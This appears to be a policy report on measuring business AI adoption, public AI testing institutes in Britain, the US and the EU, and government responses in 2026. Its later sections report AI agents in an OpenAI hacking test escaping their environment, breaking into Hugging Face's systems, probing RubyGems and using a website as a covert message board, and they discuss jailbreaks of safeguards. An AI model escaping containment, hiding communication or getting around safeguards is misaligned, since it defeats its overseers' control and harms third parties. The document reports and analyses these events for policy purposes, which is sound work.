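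A furniture maker whose accounts department uses a chatbot to chase unpaid bills would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Reported use therefore rose most, proportionally, in manufacturing, by 159%, from about 5% to about 12%. In professional services, such as law and consulting, it rose 47%, from about 23% to about 33%. Much of what those firms sell is text and analysis, so the old question already counted much of their AI use.

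Neither wording is wrong, but switching between definitions causes problems. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, notes that a business that needs AI to make what it sells "uses" AI in a different sense from one that has only automated its customer service. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by Ramp, a payments company with its own adoption index, supports the broader wording. Its author spoke to a Census economist who had opposed the change because it meant starting again and losing the trend from 2023 to 2025.

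An official who put both series on one chart would see AI use jump by eight percentage points in a few weeks, even though firms had hardly changed what they did. The growth rates are also hard to compare, because growth slowed as a percentage but sped up in percentage points per month. Under the old question, use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, or about 0.3 points a month. Under the new one, it grew from 18% to 22% in roughly eight months, which is about 35% a year, or 0.5 points a month.

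### Six figures for the same thing

Other surveys from the same months gave very different results.

| Survey | Who answers | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | US firms | About 10% use AI | September 2025 |
| Census Bureau, new question | US firms | About 18% use AI | December 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US individuals | 41% of workers use generative AI at work | November 2025 |
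| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | US executives | 78% of the workforce is at firms that use AI | November 2025 |
| Eurostat | EU firms with 10 or more employees | 20% use AI | 2025 |
| Office for National Statistics | British firms | 23% use AI | September 2025 |

Part of the spread in American estimates comes from counting firms in one survey and workers in another. Most firms are tiny, but most people work for large ones, which use AI more. The table below combines Allen's figures on American firm sizes with spring 2026 adoption rates from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The 28% is a guess, and the 19% is the rate that makes the average for all firms equal the published 19.8%.

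| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 19% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 28% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

The average rate of AI use is 19.8% when weighted by firms and about 31% when weighted by workers. The difference comes entirely from the weighting. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, made the same adjustment to survey answers from around the end of 2025, which raised the rate from 18% to 32%.

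Allen thinks the surveys disagree probably mostly because they use different samples and units, but the working paper suggests these differences matter less. Weighting by workers adds 14 points to the Census figure, which still leaves it 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The rest of the gap must come from causes that Allen treats as secondary. Executives may know more about their company's AI use than whoever fills in a government form, and they may also feel pressure to claim they use it. Firms that remember the old Census question may still report only substantial uses.

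Comparisons between countries can mislead when their surveys cover different firms. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms once a year and leaves out those with fewer than 10 employees. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of the firms covered used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, with national rates ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The American figure of 19.8% would probably be higher on Eurostat's definition, which would exclude the roughly 57% of American firms that have fewer than five employees.

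Differences in survey questions can mislead policymakers about how far one country is ahead of another in AI use. In September 2025, 23% of British firms told the Office for National Statistics that they used some form of AI technology, while the US Census Bureau's figure was about 10%. Two months later the Census Bureau broadened its question, and most of the gap disappeared.

Four research teams, including ones at the Bank of England and the Atlanta Fed, asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69% of firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. These percentages are too high to describe the typical small business, but because the questions were identical, they are a much better basis for ranking the four countries than the official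 figures.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A firm where one person drafts an email with a chatbot each fortnight gives the Census Bureau the same answer as a firm that runs its whole support desk on AI. Surveys of individuals show how much the amount of use varies. In the Real-Time Population Survey, run by academic economists, 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Among the executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

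Employers may also not know how much their staff use AI. Early surveys found that a fair number of employees used AI tools without their managers' approval or knowledge. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap between surveys, since executives now report so much use themselves. Hidden use remains a problem for a regulator who wants to know where confidential data is going.

The main question doesn't mention agents either. A firm counts as a user with either technology, so the adoption rate could stay the same even if firms moved entirely from chatbots to agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes asking workers each year whether they have used a system that attempts "multi-step computer projects independently".

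The Census Bureau collects more detail in an occasional AI supplement, which covers 15 business functions, including human resources and finance, as well as changes to training and workflow. But AI's effect on jobs is the hardest thing to learn from any of these surveys.

### The young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and found that employment of young people had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. The paper started a long argument. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs 19% below that of their peers.

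Remote work is the rival explanation for the fall in hiring of young people. Most jobs that AI can help with are done on a computer, so they can be done at home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Either cause would reduce the hiring of young people in much the same occupations. Measures of an occupation's "exposure" to AI can't separate the two, because they describe what AI could do and not what any employer has done with it.

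Economists could test the theories by comparing employers within one occupation. If hiring of young people fell at firms that use AI heavily but work on site, and held up at remote firms that use little AI, the Stanford explanation would look much stronger. The opposite pattern would favour the remote-work explanation. The comparison needs data that link each worker's age, occupation and remote-work status to whether the employer uses AI. The Census Bureau's business survey covers AI use but not workers' ages. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the unemployment rate, covers age, occupation and remote work but doesn't regularly collect data on AI use.

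The Foundation for American Innovation wants to add three monthly questions on AI to the household survey. These would be of limited help in this dispute. Workers can report using AI, but a 23-year-old who was turned down for a job can't report that the employer had bought an AI system. The sample would also contain only a few thousand workers aged 22 to 25, spread over hundreds of occupations.

The foundation's other proposal is more promising. Nearly all American employers already send their state quarterly records of each worker's pay for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation or hours. If states added these, and the Census Bureau matched the records to firms' answers about AI, researchers could track young people's hiring at firms that had and hadn't adopted AI. They would still need information on remote work. Because some firms adopt AI while restructuring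 for other reasons, researchers would also need natural experiments or comparisons of otherwise similar firms to be confident about the cause of any difference.

The right policy depends on what caused the job losses. If AI is the cause, a government might subsidise apprenticeships in exposed occupations or support young people while they retrain. If remote work is the cause, restricting AI in those occupations would bring back few of the jobs.

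### Data that companies hold

The best evidence in this dispute comes from a payroll company that decides which researchers may use its records. AI developers hold even more detailed information. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by type of work, which no statistical office can do. However, a developer has data only on its own customers, and it chooses the categories, the publication dates and what to leave out. Ramp's index similarly covers only businesses that use Ramp.

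Official statisticians survey a sample meant to represent every business, publish their definitions and invite comments before changing them, but they ask simple questions and get the answers weeks or months later. Their figures are most useful alongside AI developers' own records. Official figures could show how far a developer's customers differ from the rest of the economy, and a developer's records could show what a firm means when it says it uses AI. The foundation points out that companies currently define their data inconsistently and that researchers often can't get access to it.

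Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics set up a voluntary programme through which developers and companies that use AI could share anonymised data, according to *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, a summary from Trahan's office. A company whose figures showed large job losses would have little reason to join.

In June, New York's legislature passed a bill requiring businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, to report every year how many workers they had hired, displaced or not replaced because of AI. Businesses that don't report could face penalties of up to $500 a day, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Governor Hochul had not signed the bill as of late July. Employers would have to estimate AI's effect themselves,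 so the state would be collecting their opinions about the cause. Some may blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales because it makes the company look better.

### Adding questions to federal surveys

The same draft would give the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics one year to add or improve AI questions in several surveys, including the Current Population Survey. It would also require annual employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and later checks of the forecasts' accuracy. The draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that the House Science Committee had passed the bills sent to it, but that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

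Other members of Congress have narrower plans. According to Senator Mark Kelly's office (2026), the AI DATA Act would put AI questions in the Census Bureau's business survey every quarter for 10 years and write several labour surveys into law. Some of these surveys now lack express legal authority, which makes them easier to cut. In June, Tim Walberg, the Republican chair of the House Education and Workforce Committee, introduced a bill that would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compile figures on AI at work. Congress told the bureau in 2019 to plan how to collect such data, but seven years later the committee still saw no consistent or timely method, according to its *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI*.

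The agencies don't need a new law to change their surveys, although they need approval from the White House budget office. In September 2026 the Census Bureau was seeking comments on a plan to move three questions from the supplement into the regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). They cover generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees and, in a new question, its effect on new employees. The new question would be directly relevant to the hiring dispute, though the answers would have to be matched with other records to show whether the missing recruits were young. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions, for two years from January 2027, to the American Time Use Survey, in which people record a full day's activities (FedScoop, *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*).

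Even changing an existing survey is slow. The budget office approved the last AI supplement in principle in May 2025, the Census Bureau tested the wording and began asking the questions that November, and the results were due in spring 2026. A government that had to build the sample and the website first would take longer. Officials also need to settle the wording early, because they can't measure a rule's effect on AI adoption without comparable figures from before the rule took effect.

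### Which rules the figures can help with

Adoption figures are most useful for rules about work. A government that wanted to pay for retraining would need to know which occupations were shrinking and where. The Great American AI Act would have the Labor Department study a retraining programme alongside the new forecasts. Answers to the Census Bureau's question on hiring could show within months whether firms were cutting recruitment because of AI, well before a rise in unemployment made it obvious.

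Official statistics also help with rules for particular sectors. In May 2026 about 34% of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. A legislature considering a law on AI in recruitment could use the Census supplement to estimate how many employers it would cover and how many inspectors to hire. Firms also report whether they expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared those expectations with what happened. Firms overestimated their future use in 2023, but in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were by the second quarter of 2026. That gives officials about half a year's notice of how many firms a rule would reach.

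Statistics on AI use matter little for frontier safety. The share of firms using AI doesn't show whether a new model can deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon, and a model with no customers can still be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal OpenAI test, so no business would have reported using them. The figures could help officials judge how many firms an emergency shutdown would disrupt, but officials would also need to know whose model each firm relies on, which the Census Bureau's main question doesn't cover.

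## Do public testing institutes give regulators staff and working relationships?

Surveys of AI use can't show what an unreleased model can do, so a government has to get access to the model and have skilled people test it. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a body that can do this. Supporters of early monitoring hope these bodies will also supply the staff and contacts that a new regulator would otherwise have to find in a hurry.

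### How the three bodies began

Britain's institute started as a task force that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. Three leading developers promised it early access to their models that year. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parliament has passed no law setting out its powers, so it can't order a company to do anything.

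The Biden administration created an American AI Safety Institute the same year, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2024 the institute hired Paul Christiano, who had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended, as head of AI safety, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Within a year of taking charge, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump took office, as CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported.

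That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept testing models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and became the industry's main point of contact in the government. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so European regulators can't count on its help. By October 2026 the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

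The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is the only one of the three with a legal right to access models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand the source code or access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model), and it can appoint independent experts to test the model. It can fine a company that refuses, but only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how well this works.

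### Six, eight or ten times the money

The statement that accompanied the US budget for 2026 set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. This amount is a maximum. The same statement set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked for full funding for the following year, describes the $10 million simply as an allocation.

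Published comparisons of the British institute's funding with CAISI's vary widely. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts it at about eight times, and Winter and Bullock put it at roughly ten.

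Most of the disagreement is about the American figure. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, which is $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Its ratio of six implies a British budget of about $90 million. AP counts only the $10 million from Congress, so its ratio of eight implies about $80 million. Winter and Bullock don't give the amounts behind their ratio of ten, but it would imply $100 million if they also used $10 million for CAISI. A British budget of $85 million would be 5.7 times CAISI's funding with the loan and 8.5 times without it, so Transformer and AP could both be right.

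| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Powers in law | None | None | AI Act |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British institute's | More than 125 in all roles, according to the Commission |
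| Yearly funding | About $80–100 million, inferred from the three comparisons | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | Part of the Commission's budget |

The British staff figure comes from the ministry's annual report for the year to March 2026, which also states that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT 2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These totals don't show which body has done more, since one counts models and the other counts evaluations, and testers may evaluate the same model several times.

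### What testers do with a model

Developers submit models for testing under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American laboratories, but Meta is not among them. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

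In its announcement of the new agreements, CAISI said that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers need these versions because a normal model may refuse to write a computer virus even if it is able to, which would hide the ability. They can test the ordinary version separately to see whether its safeguards hold. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and some tests can take place on classified systems.

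British testers have spent much of their effort on safeguards. They measure, among other things, how long it takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting around a model's protections. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of such work. Finding a universal jailbreak used to take minutes, but took several hours for a newer model. The institute still found some way to bypass every system it tested, and protection varied from company to company.

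Developers describe some of this work in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately or in classified form, and developers decide what their cards include. But other researchers can learn from the British findings and not from any CAISI made.

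CAISI used to publish more, especially about foreign models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and again in May 2026, and found significant security vulnerabilities that American businesses could consider when choosing a model. CAISI could test the models without DeepSeek's cooperation because their weights are public.

Testing methods still have large gaps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can make a huge mistake along the way and still pass. AP reported in November that no standard process existed for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so even a well-funded institute would have to develop much of that process.

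### From a test result to a minister

The chief technology officer of Britain's institute, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Its director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and public bodies on cyber security. A tester who found that a new model was unusually good at breaking into networks could therefore warn the prime minister's office and the country's cyber defenders without any formal procedure.

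The public evidence that test findings influence policy is much weaker. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* promises that ministers will use the findings "to inform policy decisions" and to guide work with developers. Published findings have led companies to strengthen safeguards, but it is hard to trace a particular British rule or ministerial decision to a particular test. Private advice may have had effects that nobody outside the government can see.

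In March 2026 the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, also arranged for CAISI to help it evaluate AI models before agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft contract clause that would give the government a right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. A company that wanted federal customers would then have to accept testing, regardless of its view of voluntary agreements. The draft lists "unsolicited ideological content" among the things to test, alongside safety and truthfulness, so officials could use the clause to put political pressure on developers.

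### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 keeps early government access to AI models voluntary. It tells agencies to develop a framework under which a developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer may share it with those partners before releasing it to the public. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the order explicitly rules out using the framework to require a licence, a permit or advance clearance.

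The order gave the central technical job to agencies other than CAISI. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). They also decide how capable a model must be to count as "covered", and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd accepts that the NSA's expertise is essential but wants CAISI to work alongside it.

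Thirty days is a short time to examine a new model, and a government that first had to recruit testers would spend all of it hiring. Compulsory testing would have the same problem. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would require NSA reviews, but would let a company go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. An official said Fall's appointment had been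 "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Since then the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting head.

CAISI's reports stopped as well. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the center, and according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that month. In a letter of 26 June, Budd asked the White House to allow publication as far as possible. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to AP. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, but they don't explain why CAISI couldn't publish a summary, as the British institute does.

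Less evidence supports the claim that officials ignored CAISI's advice. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it in June, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence. *Politico* did not list Fall among the officials in the first discussions, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. That shows he joined late, though a cabinet member could still have read the results from Fall's staff.

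The White House has since drawn CAISI closer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had written to both men. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited them to help run CAISI in April. Two former officials told AP in November that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being close to the president will give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a White House that takes CAISI's advice could also stop it from publishing some findings.

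### Hiring the testers

People who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more building one. Winter and Bullock write that private pay can exceed government salaries "by orders of magnitude". Federal hiring is also slow and outdated. They say that in the EU, political pressure to represent every member state's nationals fairly makes it harder to choose the best candidate.

Britain treated recruitment as a main task from the beginning. Under both Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer, the institute had to report how many researchers it hired from leading AI companies. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's staff included people from around the world with direct experience of frontier AI. CAISI also has a reputation for having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Christiano, who has stayed through a change of president and two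 changes of name, though other staff have left.

Burns's removal may have done lasting damage to recruitment. The people best able to run a testing body have mostly worked at one of the few companies it tests. Governments can address this conflict of interest by requiring them to sell their shares, as Burns had agreed to do. But if that isn't enough to keep the job, a candidate risks giving up a fortune for a position that could last less than a week. Winter and Bullock propose a "reserve corps" of private experts who would advise the government in an emergency. This would be cheaper than hiring them, but the conflict of interest would be greater because they would still work for their employers.

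### New York builds its own

In November 2026 Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. According to The Paypers, the center will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems. It will also help DIGIT, the state's new AI office, review the safety frameworks that companies submit under the new RAISE Act. The state first announced the project in January, with $55 million in donations and capital.

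That is more than five years of CAISI's funding from Congress, though capital money is easier to spend on buildings and computers than on salaries. The center could be especially useful to DIGIT, which hired its first full-time employee in September and can't have many people able to judge frontier developers' technical safety frameworks. A university can also employ researchers on academic terms and train students who later work for the state.

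The RAISE Act requires companies to hand over documents but not models. The center can test any model sold to the public, but it will need a developer's agreement to see one before release or without its safeguards. A developer that already gives the US and British governments early access may not want to repeat the process with a state university. DIGIT's power to ask for more information might help, but using it to demand a model would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit.

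### Would the experience speed up a law?

Finding staff is probably the slowest part of setting up compulsory testing. The American institute agreed terms with its first two developers within a year of getting a director, while the British institute had only a little over 100 technical staff in March 2026, more than two years after it opened. A legislature can replace voluntary agreements with a legal requirement to give access, as the EU did, but passing a law doesn't supply a hundred experienced testers. If Parliament made testing compulsory next year, the British institute could start work almost at once. For compulsory testing alone, already having an institute might well save a year or more.

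This benefit depends on lawmakers giving the work to the people who have the experience. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give it to the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking and less about biology. The draft Great American AI Act would make better use of CAISI, moving it out of NIST and having it license the independent organisations that audit developers. CAISI's staff have run such tests themselves, so they would be well placed to judge which auditors are competent. According to Transformer, companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A narrower bill would write CAISI's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for a future president to close the center, but developers would still have no duty to cooperate with it.

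However, expertise doesn't make politicians decide sooner. Britain has a much larger testing institute than the United States and still has no law on frontier models. US officials restricted Anthropic's models with the Commerce Department's existing export controls and did not need CAISI's agreement. Testers can tell a government that a model is dangerous and help it enforce a rule, but politicians decide whether to make the rule and may ignore the testers' advice.

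### Depending on the companies

An institute without legal powers has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, because a developer embarrassed by its published findings can give its testers less time with the next model, or none. Testers may also hope to work for the developer one day. Under these pressures, even a tester who isn't corrupt might soften a sentence or leave a doubtful result out of a report.

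There is little sign so far that developers have silenced the institutes. The British institute has said publicly that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish its findings about their own models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while fighting the Pentagon in court, which suggests that working relationships between technical staff can survive a bitter dispute higher up. The documented interference came from the White House. But softened findings would be hard to detect from outside, and developers have an interest in supporting a tester that can't punish them.

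A legal right of access would protect testers from being shut out, but it might make companies less helpful. A developer that has to provide a model can do the minimum, whereas a willing one may lend engineers and point out weaknesses. The EU's AI Office can ask for voluntary cooperation and keep its legal powers in reserve. Britain and the United States could get part of the same protection by writing into their agreements that the institute will publish a summary of each test by a fixed date, even if the developer or the government dislikes the result. Outsiders can't easily check what the American agreements say about this. In May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

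## Have governments with more information about developers acted faster?

If monitoring shortens lead times, governments that already knew a lot about AI developers should respond sooner when something goes wrong. Three episodes in 2026 allow a rough check. The US government had helped test the model it later restricted, and the European Union had been collecting safety documents from developers for a year. Australia had a new AI Safety Institute but no law requiring developers to give it information.

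### Two models switched off on a Friday evening

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public version of its Mythos line, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that stop it answering many questions about cyber security and biology. Only a small group of organisations could use Mythos 5.

At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

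According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company gathered that officials had heard of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, adds that officials described the method only verbally, and that it amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass.

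The government thought the problem was far more serious. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that the bypass supposedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold also reported that the warning came from a "trusted partner", which CNN learned was Amazon. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and outsiders can't judge how serious it was without the government's evidence.

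Officials had plenty of information about the model. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped to attack Fable's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. CAISI apparently tested the model again days before the order.

The date Amazon reported the bypass isn't public. Fable 5 had been on sale for at most 11 days when the letter arrived, so the government acted within that time if Amazon found the bypass after the launch. It could move that quickly because it already had export-control powers and didn't need a vote. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.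 Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that this use raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model at all.

The order was a poor fit for the problem because it divided users by nationality, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. In practice it worked as a recall, which stopped anyone from misusing Fable through the jailbreak but also took the model away from everyone using it properly. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

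Commerce lifted the suspension after negotiations with Anthropic. It let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Gold's report says the company had worked with officials to address "undisclosed risks", so it isn't clear what had made Fable safer by the end of the month. Transformer attributes the reversal partly to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who pressed Commerce to reach an agreement with Anthropic.

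The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials had testers, agreements and a working relationship with both companies, but still had to invent a procedure for each model.

### Brussels and the Hugging Face attack

The European case began on 9 July, when an agent in OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability found an unknown flaw in software that stored downloaded code and used it to reach the open internet. It then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion the following week, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility by 22 July, when LaPresse's *Usa, OpenAI denuncia incidente “senza precedenti”* (2026)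 appeared. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins it had found in its own test logs.

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had also notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. Advocates of early monitoring hope for this kind of contact, but the Commission could not yet compel either company to answer questions because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

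Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had first used its investigatory powers in the week of 24 August. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, three days after Euractiv's report.) The Commission therefore acted 33 to 35 days after OpenAI's admission and 22 to 24 days after its powers began. Its first formal act was to send a set of information requests, which companies are legally required to answer. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

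The August requests answered the incident only in part. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that they asked:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety advice;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, so monitoring of released models would not have caught them, and nobody had stolen anything from OpenAI. The relevant question was whether the test environment could hold the model. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen said on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Without the text of the requests, it is hard to tell whether containment was a main subject in August or became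 one later.

In the same week, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, so the August requests look more like the start of general enforcement than a response to one attack. The attack came up more directly in the autumn, when Virkkunen confirmed to the German news agency dpa, in *KI-Angriffe*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies she had asked for information. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two American companies insufficient. By 24 November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had asked them for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. These are the first questions most investigators would ask after a break-in, and the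 newsletter reported them four months after OpenAI's admission.

Earlier monitoring saved the Commission some work. Virkkunen said that some developers received no safety request because her officials had been in close contact with them for months. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal approaches. A regulator starting from nothing on 2 August would have had to write to every developer or spend weeks finding out which ones were behind.

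The reports that companies chose to send still left large gaps. In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed this on 11 September. The Commission confirmed a week later that OpenAI had not formally reported it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also had not reported an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the Act's phrase "serious incidents" narrowly.

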